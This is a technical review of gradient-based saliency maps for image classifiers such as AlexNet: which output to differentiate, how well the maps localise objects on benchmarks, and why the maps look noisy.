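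Recent work often differentiates the score to avoid the shrinking gradient of the probability. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples with missing images or text, uses the score of the predicted class for this reason. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does the same for language models, and adds that errors made at the softmax would spread through the rest of the calculation. For image classifiers, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) defines the plain gradient map as the gradient of the predicted class's score, as in 2013.

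### Adding the same function to every score

The main objection to the score comes from a simple property of the softmax. If every score rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, and the amount can differ from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g of the image to all the scores:

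S̃_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x) for every class k

Adding the same function g of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to each score gradient. Since g can be any function, the score map can be made to show almost anything. The log-probability gradient does not change because ∇g appears in both of its terms and cancels.

In the three-class example, suppose g has a derivative of −2 at the fur pixel and 0 at the ear pixel. The fur pixel's score derivatives change from (2, 2, 0) to (0, 0, −2). The cat-score map is then zero at the fur and ranks the ear first, although the classifier behaves as before. The derivative of log p_cat at the fur is still 0.1. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single class's score gradient may reveal little about how the network distinguishes classes, and advise against using it for explanations.

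Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network. They took VGG19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, and summed the activations of all the feature maps at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. They multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. The altered network classified images exactly as before, but its score-based Grad-CAM maps moved to the top-left corner, whether the chosen class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The probability-based maps did not change. Someone could tamper with a shared model this way, and tests of its predictions would not reveal the change.

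*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes the combined output S_c + log p_c, which solves only part of the problem. This output keeps a usable gradient when p_c is near 1, but it still includes the shift g through S_c.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a different manipulation that also affects the log probability. They add a very small, very rapid ripple to the loss. The loss barely changes, but its gradient can greatly change because the ripple is steep. The ripple slightly alters the network's output, whereas the shift leaves every probability unchanged.

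### Does ordinary training produce such a shift?

Lerma and Lucas deliberately added the shift to their network. They call it "conceivable" that one could arise unintentionally, because the original and altered networks fit the training data equally well. But the arithmetic of training makes a large shift unlikely in AlexNet.

The gradients of the training loss with respect to the class scores are those of log p_c with the signs reversed, so they also add up to zero over the classes. Training therefore never pushes all the scores up or down together.

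In AlexNet's last layer, a training example changes each class's row of weights in proportion to the signal at that class, so the changes cancel when averaged over the 1,000 rows. The average row stays at its random starting value, except that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, pulls it towards zero. That starting value is already small, because the average of 1,000 independent random rows is only about 3% as large as a typical row. The average of the 1,000 scores should therefore hardly depend on the image. The cancellation holds for standard gradient descent with momentum, which was used to train AlexNet, but it is not exact for some newer methods, such as Adam, that rescale the change to each weight separately. The result can be checked by averaging the rows of `model.classifier[6].weight` in torchvision's AlexNet.

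An experiment on another network fits this reasoning. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang computed Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG19, after training it further to recognise 200 kinds of bird. Subtracting the unweighted average of the other classes' maps from a class's score map left the score map almost unchanged, as expected if the average score hardly varies with the image.

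The score and log-probability maps can disagree even without any shift. If the fur pixel's score derivatives are (2, 2, −4), they add up to zero, as ordinary training would roughly require. The cat-score map still ranks the fur above the ear, by 2 to 1, and the log-probability map still ranks the ear above the fur, by 0.55 to 0.3. When the average score is constant, a score gradient in effect compares the class with the unweighted average of all 1,000 classes, most of which, such as accordions and fire engines, are nothing like a cat. The log-probability gradient compares the class mainly with the other classes with high predicted probabilities.

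Srinivas and Fleuret do not settle why ordinary training produces such orderly score gradients, but they suggest that the scores also contain a rough model of what each class's images look like.

### Experimental comparisons

Wang and Wang favor the probability, arguing that people who ask why a picture is a cat usually mean why it is a cat and not something else. They also point to two-class classifiers, which can have either a single score or two scores and a softmax. With two scores, only the difference between them affects the probabilities. Explaining one of the two scores alone would therefore give a different answer from explaining the single score, even though the classifiers are equivalent.

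They tested the idea on nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each image, they changed every colour value slightly in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. Following the probability gradient raised the target class's probability and the accuracy, while following the score gradient mainly raised the score. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, obtained similar results but noted that they were expected, because each gradient points in the direction that raises its own output.

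A test with the bird network helps show when the choice matters. Wang and Wang chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, and blurred the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as negative for that species. They then measured that species' share of the top two species' combined probability.

| Share of the second species | Before blurring | After blurring, score map | After blurring, probability map |
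|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The probability map was much better at finding what separates two similar bird species. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the advantage nearly disappeared. Blurring the negative regions for the top species left its share at 0.98 with either map. They suggest that the maps of the many other unlikely classes largely cancel out. They also found that score gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher scores, so the winning class's gradient dominates the comparison.

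The score did better than the probability in a test of location from *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024). Yang, Akhtar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to give a fixed answer whenever an image contained a certain watermark, so they knew which pixels caused the answer. They then counted how many of the watermark's pixels were among the brightest in each map. For methods based on input gradients, the count was higher in score maps than in probability maps. Results for these methods were mixed on a second measure, which replaced the brightest pixels with those of the clean image and checked whether the network still gave the fixed answer. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with the probability.

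Yang and colleagues recommend the score for gradient maps, but the difference between the score and the probability narrowed as the number of classes grew. They compared the two on small images in 10 classes, on traffic signs, and on ImageNet, which is the closest to AlexNet's task. Their networks gave very high probabilities when the watermark was present, which shrinks the probability gradient and may have contributed to the score's advantage.

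Methods that add up gradients over many altered images can behave differently. Integrated gradients, for example, adds them up along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The probability changes along the way, so its effect on the size of each gradient doesn't cancel out. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a method of this kind on three datasets and three classifiers. In all nine combinations, switching from the probability to the score worsened the results on a test that replaces pixels in the order given by the map. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommended the probability for such methods and the score for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

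### An output for "cat"

The choice is likely to matter when AlexNet classifies a photograph of a cat. ImageNet has five classes of domestic cat: tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian. AlexNet often divides its probability among them, so the most probable class other than "tabby" may be "tiger cat". The log-probability map for "tabby" then mostly shows what distinguishes the two coats and leaves out many of the features that identify the animal as a cat, which the score map for "tabby" keeps.

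Another option is to add up the probabilities of the five classes and differentiate the logarithm of the sum. The five classes no longer compete with one another, and the gradient shows what favours any cat over everything else. Tabby is class 281 and the other four follow it, so this takes one line of code:

```python
output = scores.log_softmax(dim=0)[281:286].logsumexp(dim=0)
```

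## How accurately do the maps locate the object?

In gradient maps from lecture slides, the background is mostly dark, as in Guerzhoy's map of a kitten. In Fleuret's AlexNet map of a dog, the large derivatives are concentrated around the head, and the body is fainter. Fleuret found the same pattern with a cruder test on VGG19, a later network. Covering part of the photograph with a 32-pixel square of average colour lowered the "labrador" output most when the square hid the dog's head. But all these gradient maps are speckled, as is the AlexNet map for "deer" in *Interpretability and Large-scale Generative Models*, a lecture by Ba and Wang.

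Researchers have measured how often the bright pixels fall on the object by comparing maps with boxes and outlines that people drew on thousands of photographs. A handful of pictures would be too few to show this. The results vary a lot, mainly with whether the researchers supplied the correct class, how they processed the map, and what they counted as a hit.

### What counts as a correct box

Tests on ImageNet usually turn the map into a box and compare it with the true box. They score the match by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5.

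The rule tolerates errors in position much more than errors in size. A predicted box with the right size and shape that sits a third of its width too far to the left has a ratio of exactly 0.5. A box around a cat's head that takes up 30% of the cat's full box scores only 0.3 and fails, although all of it lies on the cat. This matters for gradient maps because their bright pixels often cluster on one part of the animal.

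### The 2013 challenge

Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The maps came from an AlexNet-type network trained without bounding boxes. Entrants could make five guesses per photograph, each with a class and a box. A photograph counted as an error if no guess had both the right class and a correct box.

They turned each map into a box in four steps:

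1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, which are the brightest 5%, as samples of the object. The pixels below the 30% quantile served as samples of the background. The remaining 65% were undecided.
2. They fitted a colour model to each sample. Each model was a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so it could represent an object with several colours.
3. They ran GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm that labels every pixel as object or background.
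4. They kept the largest connected piece of the object and drew the tightest box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes. GraphCut looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost, which has two parts:

cost = Σ (mismatch between a pixel's colour and the colour model for its label) + Σ (penalty for each pair of neighbours with different labels)

The penalty is high if the two neighbours have similar colours, so the boundary tends to run along edges in the photograph.

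The method had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% on the test images. The challenge winner, which unlike this method trained on bounding boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The Oxford group's own entry from the year before also trained on boxes but had an error of 50.0% on the same images. Some of the improvement over that entry presumably came from better classification, since the older entry relied on hand-designed image features.

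### How much the colour segmentation may have helped

Simonyan and colleagues added the segmentation to recover the parts of an object that the map misses. Suppose the brightest pixels lie on the face of a black cat on a lawn. The colour model for the object is mostly black, so GraphCut can extend the region to the back and tail, where the gradient may be almost zero. The final box fits the cat, but the map supplied little more than a sample of its colour. If the cat were a tabby on a brown rug, GraphCut could extend the region across the rug.

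The quantiles also hide differences between maps. They depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so a few extreme derivatives don't distort them, but every map yields the same number of object samples. A 224 by 224 map yields about 2,500. An object 30 pixels wide and 30 high covers only 900 pixels, so at least 1,600 of the samples must lie outside it.

The paper gives no error rate without GraphCut, so it is unclear how much GraphCut contributed. The errors in the boxes can still be separated from those in the classes. If the network's top-5 classification error on the test images was about the same as the 17.7% on the validation images, then about 82.3% of the test images had the right class, and about 28.7% had the right class but the wrong box. The boxes therefore failed on roughly 35% of the correctly classified images, even with the segmentation.

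### The rerun on AlexNet

Two years later, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) tested gradient maps on AlexNet itself, as a comparison for a new method, class activation maps. On the ImageNet validation images, the gradient maps had a localisation error of 65.17% with one guess and 52.64% with five. The paper also tested gradient maps on two later networks, VGGnet and GoogLeNet. The last column below comes from separating class and box errors in the paper's results in the same way.

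| Network | Classification error (top-1, top-5) | Localisation error (top-1, top-5) | Wrong box despite right class (top-1, top-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6%, 19.5% | 65.17%, 52.64% | 39%, 41% |
| VGGnet | 31.2%, 11.4% | 61.12%, 51.46% | 43%, 45% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9%, 11.3% | 61.31%, 50.55% | 43%, 44% |

Most of AlexNet's 65.17% error is therefore misclassification. When AlexNet classifies a photograph correctly, its gradient box is wrong about four times in ten, slightly less often than those of the two better classifiers. The photographs it classifies correctly are probably the easier ones, with large and clearly visible objects, so this lower failure rate doesn't show that AlexNet is better at locating objects.

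The top-5 error of 52.64% is about six points worse than the 46.4% from 2013. Zhou and colleagues list both figures under "backprop", but they come from different networks and different photographs. The difference in photographs probably matters little, because one of the class activation networks in the same paper had nearly identical errors on both sets of photographs, 43.0% and 42.9%. The networks' classification errors differ by 1.8 points, which accounts for about one point of the gap.

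The other five points or so must come from how the boxes were drawn, and GraphCut is an obvious candidate. For class activation maps, Zhou and colleagues kept all pixels above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They mention no colour segmentation, and they don't specify how they processed the gradient maps. Applying the 20% rule directly to a speckled gradient map would often leave scattered dots and a tiny box, so they may well have smoothed the maps or used another threshold. The five points are therefore only a rough indication of how much the segmentation helped.

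For comparison, an AlexNet trained on boxes had a top-5 localisation error of 34.2% on the test images.

### A box that ignores the photograph

People tend to photograph things up close and in the middle of the frame, so even a fixed box will often be correct. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) measured how often in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, where they compared several methods on the ImageNet validation images using GoogLeNet. They gave each method the correct class, so classification errors didn't count.

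| Box | Localisation error, class given |
|---|---|
| From the gradient map | 41.7% |
| Central box covering half the image | 46.3% |
| Whole image | 59.7% |

The gradient beat the central box by only 4.6 points. The central box did better than two published methods in the comparison, including class activation maps (48.1%).

The whole-image result helps to explain this. The intersection over union of an object's box with the whole image is the share of the image that the object's box covers. A success rate of 40.3% means that in about two photographs out of five, an object's box covers at least half the picture. A central box with half the image's area can also be correct for smaller objects. If the object is centred and its box has the same proportions as the image, the central box is correct whenever the object's box covers at least a quarter of the image.

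The central box doesn't depend on the network, so its 46.3% error applies to AlexNet too. (The 46.4% error from 2013 is close only by coincidence, because it also counts wrong class guesses.) Combining the central box with AlexNet's class guesses gives a rough baseline for the results of Zhou and colleagues. If the box were correct equally often for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs, the error would be about 57% with five guesses and 69% with one. The gradient's errors of 52.64% and 65.17% are each about four points lower, similar to the margin on GoogLeNet. The 2013 entry, which used segmentation, has an error about nine points below the corresponding baseline. The true margins may be smaller, because the central box probably works better on photographs that the network classifies correctly.

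The margin is small partly because of how software turns a map into a box. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, also tested GoogLeNet with the class given and found an error of 41.6% for the gradient. They kept every pixel brighter than a multiple of the map's average and drew the tightest box around them all. The best multiple was 5 for the gradient and 1 for class activation maps. With such a rule, one bright speck in a corner stretches the box across the image, even if the other pixels fit the object well.

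### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, which avoids the problem of drawing a box by using only the brightest point of the map. The game counts a hit if that point falls on an object of the named class, so the map doesn't have to cover the whole object. They supplied the class, so the game measures only location.

One of the networks Zhang and colleagues tested was CNN-S, an AlexNet-type network. They took a version trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer for the classes in PASCAL VOC07 and COCO. These collections are harder than ImageNet because many of their photographs show several kinds of object. The test used 4,952 photographs from VOC07, with boxes marking the objects, and about 40,000 from COCO, with exact outlines. Zhang and colleagues also selected a difficult subset of each collection, in which the named objects cover less than a quarter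 of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The baseline always points at the centre of the image.

| Photographs | Image centre | Gradient, CNN-S | Gradient, VGG16 | Gradient, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, all | 69.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| VOC07, difficult | 42.6% | 59.8% | 56.8% | 61.4% |
| COCO, all | 27.7% | 38.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| COCO, difficult | 19.4% | 30.1% | 30.7% | 36.3% |

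On VOC07 as a whole, the gradient of CNN-S scores 9 points higher than always pointing at the centre of the image. On the difficult subset, where pointing at the centre works less well, the lead is 17 points. This is the best evidence that the maps of an AlexNet-type network contain information about location that photographers' tendency to centre objects doesn't explain. CNN-S also scores close to VGG16, a later network. On all of VOC07, the plain gradient of CNN-S comes within 0.1 points of the best method in the study, which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves. On COCO, however, the brightest point misses the object in more than 60% of cases.

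These scores are for blurred maps. Zhang and colleagues combined the three colours as in 2013, then blurred the gradient maps because they were "sparse and noisy at the pixel level". The blur had a standard deviation of 2% of the image's longer side, or 6 pixels for an image 300 pixels wide. The brightest point of a blurred map is the centre of a bright cluster, so an isolated speck counts for less. They report that blurring improved the scores only slightly.

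They also enlarged every object by a margin of 15 pixels to make the comparison fair for class activation maps, which can be as coarse as 7 cells across. This margin is generous for small objects. An object of 60 by 60 pixels becomes a target of 90 by 90, with 2.25 times the area. A gradient map has one value per pixel, so it doesn't need the margin, and its score on exact outlines would be lower. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, a 2026 paper on interpreting vision models, still uses the margin for the same reason.

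Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much harder small objects are to locate. They trained GoogLeNet on about 18,000 image tags and used its gradient maps to match phrases such as "a red hat" to regions of a photograph. A separate program proposed 500 regions per photograph, which they ranked using the maps. The top-ranked region was correct for 24.3% of all phrases, compared with 10.7% under the program's own ranking. For objects covering less than a quarter of the image, the maps didn't improve the top choice, which was correct for 7.6% of phrases compared with 7.7% under the program's ranking. They did raise the share of these phrases with a correct region in the top five, from 22.4% to 32.9%.

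### How localisation tests can mislead

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined the field of locating objects with networks trained only on class labels. They left out input gradients, which researchers seldom entered in the field's benchmarks, but most of their criticisms apply to the results above.

The usual localisation error rate depends on both classification and localisation, so a network can improve its score by classifying better, without drawing better boxes. Choe and colleagues therefore recommend always supplying the correct class, as Dabkowski and Gal did.

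A brightness threshold turns a map into a box. Designers often choose this threshold by checking the results against true boxes, even when they say their method needs no boxes for training. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), lists how six methods made this choice. One team had tried a range of values, and another had looked at "a few qualitative results". The 41.6% that Zhang and colleagues found for GoogLeNet's gradient also relied on true boxes, since they picked the multiple of 5 on a separate set of photographs with known boxes.

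To see how much these choices matter, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of boxes for tuning and its own best threshold. Under these conditions, the best of five later methods beat class activation maps by only 0.3 points on average, although published results had suggested steady progress on ImageNet since class activation maps appeared. A smooth spot in the centre of the image, which uses no network, reached a box accuracy of 52.5%, against 61% to 65% for class activation maps. Its error of 47.5% is close to the 46.3% of Dabkowski and Gal's central box. A simple model trained directly on the ten boxed photographs per class that the other methods used for tuning did better than all of them.

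*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a 2024 follow-up, went further and removed all true boxes from tuning. Accuracy fell markedly when the model was chosen using only class labels and the threshold was set using only the image itself. Using approximate boxes from ready-made programs restored most of the lost accuracy.

Choe and colleagues also argue that class labels alone can't define the localisation task. Suppose an image patch showing a duck's head makes "duck" 90% likely, a patch of water 60% and a patch showing the duck's feet 40%. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold gives the outline of the duck, even though all three probabilities are correct. A map can therefore fail a localisation test because it accurately reflects what the network learned.

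Recent studies compare maps with simple baselines more strictly. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, recognising AI-generated photographs, and compared maps with random noise, a central spot and the edges in the image. On photographs with a known edited region, their best map located the region no better than the central spot did. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods, including the plain gradient, on eight networks newer than AlexNet. They found that high pointing-game scores based on boxes largely reflect how easy the targets are to hit. The methods did less well when tested against exact outlines and scored on how much of the map's brightness lay inside them.

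### Several photographs in one image

One way to remove the advantage of the centre is to combine photographs of different classes into a grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, placed four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and computed a map for the class of one of them. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence on their own. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the correct photograph:

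score = positive values in the correct photograph / positive values in the whole grid

A map with no information about location would score about 0.25. On VGG11 and ResNet18, the gradient scored only a little higher, because its positive values were barely more concentrated inside the correct photograph than outside it.

This doesn't contradict the pointing game results, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose 95% of a map's positive value is spread evenly over the four photographs and the other 5% forms a bright spot on the right object. The grid score is then 0.29, barely above chance, but the map scores a hit in the pointing game because its brightest point is on the object. Speckle over the rest of the image lowers the grid score but affects the pointing game only if it is brighter than the spot on the object.

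Rao and colleagues also built a version in which each photograph had its own classifier output, which the other three could not influence. The gradient maps were then almost perfect, because the derivative with respect to a pixel that cannot affect the output is exactly zero. The values outside the correct photograph in the ordinary grid are therefore calculated correctly, since small changes to those pixels do alter the score, for instance when two of the photographs show dogs of different breeds.

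The speckle contains some information about location. When Rao and colleagues multiplied each derivative by the pixel's value and blurred the resulting map heavily, the correct photograph stood out much more clearly on VGG11. The blur let positive and negative values cancel, which can't happen once a map contains only absolute values. Blurring didn't help on ResNet18, probably because that network uses batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers. AlexNet has no batch normalisation, so it probably behaves more like VGG11.

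*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) repeated the grid test on ResNet18 and kept only the map values that were stable when noise was added to the image. This raised the scores of gradient-based maps at the input, possibly by removing values in the wrong photographs.

For AlexNet and its close variants, a cluster of bright pixels is a useful clue to where an object is, especially when the object is small and off-centre. A single bright pixel means very little. The map is a poor guide to the object's size and outline, for which a fixed box in the middle of the picture does almost as well. In the lecture example, the map is evidence that the cat is on the left of the picture, but not that its body ends where the speckle does.

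## Why are the maps so noisy?

Two faults make a gradient map look noisy. In the map for a photo of a cat, parts of the cat are dark although they surely matter to the score, and scattered pixels on the wall behind it are bright. Researchers have proposed at least seven causes, most of which mainly explain one of the two faults. Nearly all the experiments on these causes used networks other than AlexNet.

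### Cancellation between positions

In the Toronto lectures, Guerzhoy attributes the noise to cancellation between cat detectors at different positions, which can bring a pixel's overall effect on the "kitten" output to zero. The pixel is then dark, even if it lies on the kitten's nose.

An example with three pixels shows the arithmetic. The pixels have values (3, 2, 1), and the filter (1, −1) responds where brightness drops from left to right. Its two responses are 3 − 2 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1. The ReLU leaves both unchanged, so if the score is their sum, it equals 2. The first pixel affects only the first response, with weight 1, and the third affects only the second, with weight −1. The middle pixel affects both, with weights −1 and 1, which cancel, so the gradient is (1, 0, −1).

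The middle pixel is black in the map because the score's derivative with respect to it is zero. That derivative is correct, since the score stays at 2 while the pixel's value is between 1 and 3. The pixel affects the score only outside that range. Setting it to 0 changes the responses to 3 and −1, and setting it to 4 changes them to −1 and 3. The ReLU turns the negative response into zero, so the score rises to 3 in both cases.

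In AlexNet, the effects would rarely cancel exactly. The last step of the backward pass can add up 864 products to get one derivative. If these had equal sizes and random signs, their sum would typically be about 29 (the square root of 864) times the size of a single product, compared with 864 times if all the signs agreed. The next pixel lines up with different filter weights, so it gets a different remainder. Cancellation can therefore leave speckle as well as dark patches.

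A weakness of this explanation is that cancellation needs detectors that are at least partly active in the wrong places. A kitten detector should be inactive where there is no kitten, and an inactive ReLU passes no gradient back. Guerzhoy draws a pixel that feeds a cat-eye detector at one position and a dog-ear detector 20 rows and columns away, so the pixel could count for the cat through one and against it through the other.

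Nobody appears to have published a direct test on AlexNet. A simple one would compare the sum of the products at each pixel with the sum of their absolute values. The closest published experiment is in *Understanding CNNs from excitations* (2022), which traces positive and negative contributions separately through AlexNet and VGG-16. Removing the most negative pixels of the combined map raised the probability of the target class in AlexNet, as expected if those pixels counted against it, but lowered it in VGG-16. The AlexNet result is consistent with the network mixing evidence for and against a class, but it doesn't show that the two cancel at the same pixel.

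If cancellation causes the noise, keeping negative signals out of the sum should reduce it. Guided backpropagation does this at each ReLU, though Grosse and Ba call it "a total hack". *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) justifies the method by arguing that any photograph lacks far more features than it contains, so evidence about absent features is little help in working out what the network found.

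Zemel's 2021 lecture, which gives local sensitivity as the reason instead, offers averaging over noisy copies of the photograph as the remedy.

### Slopes that change over tiny distances

A function can look almost straight and still have a wildly varying slope. Take a score that depends on one pixel value x:

S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x)

Suppose a class score depends on the brightness x of one pixel as x + 0.01 sin(200x). The score never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 2 cos(200x), varies between −1 and 3. Someone who measured the derivative at a single point might conclude that the pixel has no effect, or that brightening it lowers the score, even though the average slope over any visible change in brightness is about 1.

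Apart from the effect of normalisation, the gradient of AlexNet's score stays constant as the image changes until a ReLU switches on or off or max pooling selects a different position, and then it jumps. If the jumps are large and close together, the gradient at one photograph depends partly on where that photograph happens to lie between them.

Smilkov and colleagues looked for such jumps in Inception v3. They took a photograph, added noise too faint to see, and moved in small steps along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. At each step they recorded the red, green and blue derivatives of one pixel, as fractions of the largest derivative in the image. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the three derivatives changed considerably. This is direct evidence that the derivatives fluctuate rapidly, though the published plot covers only one pixel of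 one photograph.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of n noisy copies:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with new Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ for each copy

M_c is the ordinary gradient of the score for class c. In the wave example, averaging over noise with σ = 0.01 shrinks the swing around the true slope from ±2 to ±0.27, and σ = 0.02 practically removes it. If the fluctuations are independent across copies, averaging 50 copies reduces them by a factor of about seven. Halving them again would take 200 copies, which fits Smilkov and colleagues' observation that the maps hardly changed beyond 50.

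In the SmoothGrad paper, the researchers inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave the best maps. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 25 to 50 levels, which is plainly visible as grain. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes the network's behaviour over a much wider range of images than a plain gradient does.

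Smilkov and colleagues call the link between fluctuating gradients and noisy maps a conjecture, and point out that the added noise may help for another reason, such as affecting some textures more than others. A cleaner averaged map doesn't prove that what the averaging removed was meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) relates the averaging to the gradient of a smoothed version of the function, and *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the result may not faithfully represent the original gradient. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some noise remains even at SmoothGrad's theoretical limit.

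The map also depends on σ. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) splits the network's output into waves of different frequencies along each pixel's range of values. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, which is how a ripple of height 0.01 produced a swing of 2 in the example. Averaging over noisy copies damps the highest-frequency waves most. Together, these two effects emphasise a middle band of frequencies, and σ determines where that band lies. The paper proves that, for a variant that averages squared gradients, changing σ can produce contradictory maps.

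A simpler alternative to SmoothGrad is to blur the finished map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares them on the grid test, using maps that multiply gradients by the pixel values. Blurring located the correct photograph significantly better than SmoothGrad, except for one of the methods on ResNet18, and took much less computation.

### Shattered gradients

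Depth could explain why gradients vary so quickly. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied networks with random weights, 200 ReLUs per layer and a single number as input. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

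The derivative is a sum over all the paths from input to output on which every ReLU is active. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and half of those units are also active for the other input. Each layer then halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common, so after L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L. For AlexNet's seven layers of ReLUs, this would be 1/128.

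That figure probably overstates the problem for AlexNet. The calculation applies to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. It also assumes that the active units for two inputs overlap only as much as they would by chance, which is plausible for a cat and a fire engine but not for a photograph and a nearly identical copy. Finally, the calculation concerns how the gradient changes from one image to the next, whereas speckle is variation between neighbouring pixels of one map.

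Two later results also count against depth as the main cause. According to the theory, the gradients of ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shatter much more slowly, yet their maps are noisy too. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) varied network depth and found that it had little effect on how quickly the fine detail in the maps fell off. Shattering remains a popular explanation. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, gives it as the reason for noisy gradient maps.

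### Saturation

A feature can be so clearly present that a little more or less of it makes no difference. Suppose x is the strength of the whiskers in a photograph and their contribution to the cat score is

S(x) = 5 − max(0, 5 − 2x)

The contribution rises with a slope of 2 until x reaches 2.5, and then stays at 5. In a photograph with x = 4, the derivative is zero, although removing the whiskers would lower the cat score by 5 points. Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value doesn't fix this, because 4 × 0 is zero.

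Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, average the derivative over the whole way from a neutral baseline x′ to the photograph x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂S/∂x_i over the straight line from x′ to x

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 over the first 2.5 units and 0 over the remaining 1.5. The average slope is 1.25, and 4 × 1.25 = 5, which is exactly the whiskers' contribution. Software approximates this average by sampling the slope at a limited number of points. Five points, at 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6, have slopes of 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, which gives a contribution of 4.8.

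Saturation explains dark pixels on the cat. It can make the background look worse only indirectly, because when the gradients on the cat are small, rescaling the map for display also brightens everything else. If saturation were the main cause of the speckle, integrated gradients should remove most of it.

Mehrpanah and Gamba's group measured graininess by a map's "expected frequency", which is higher when the map contains more fine detail. For a small convolutional network with ReLUs, it was 0.390 for the plain gradient, 0.396 for integrated gradients and 0.286 for SmoothGrad. For ResNet50, the values were closer together, at 0.263, 0.253 and 0.247 respectively.

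Integrated gradients do make the maps more faithful to the model. *Saliency strikes back* tested maps on ResNet50 by adding and removing pixels in the order each map gives and recording how quickly the predicted probability changes. On the resulting faithfulness score, where higher is better, the plain gradient scored 0.18 and integrated gradients 0.24. Saturation therefore seems to be one reason gradients miss important features, but a poor explanation for the noise.

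### Irrelevant features that pass the ReLUs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers were building new methods on explanations nobody had rigorously verified. Their own explanation starts with the background. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not the feature behind it helps to identify the object. Grass or a patterned curtain can activate many units, and each active unit lets gradient through during backpropagation, so the background appears in the map even though the network could classify the image without it.

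They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the rest of the picture was enough for the task. The gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch, including its inner 8 by 8 pixels, which the first layer's filters could cover without touching the real picture.

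The experiment by Kim and colleagues doesn't quite support their conclusion that gradient maps can be untruthful. A nonzero derivative means that changing the patch would change the score, and presumably it would. In the version of the test that measured how much of each map fell on the patch, all the images had the same patch. The patch therefore carried no information about the class, but the network also had no examples from which to learn to ignore changes there, so it remained sensitive to them.

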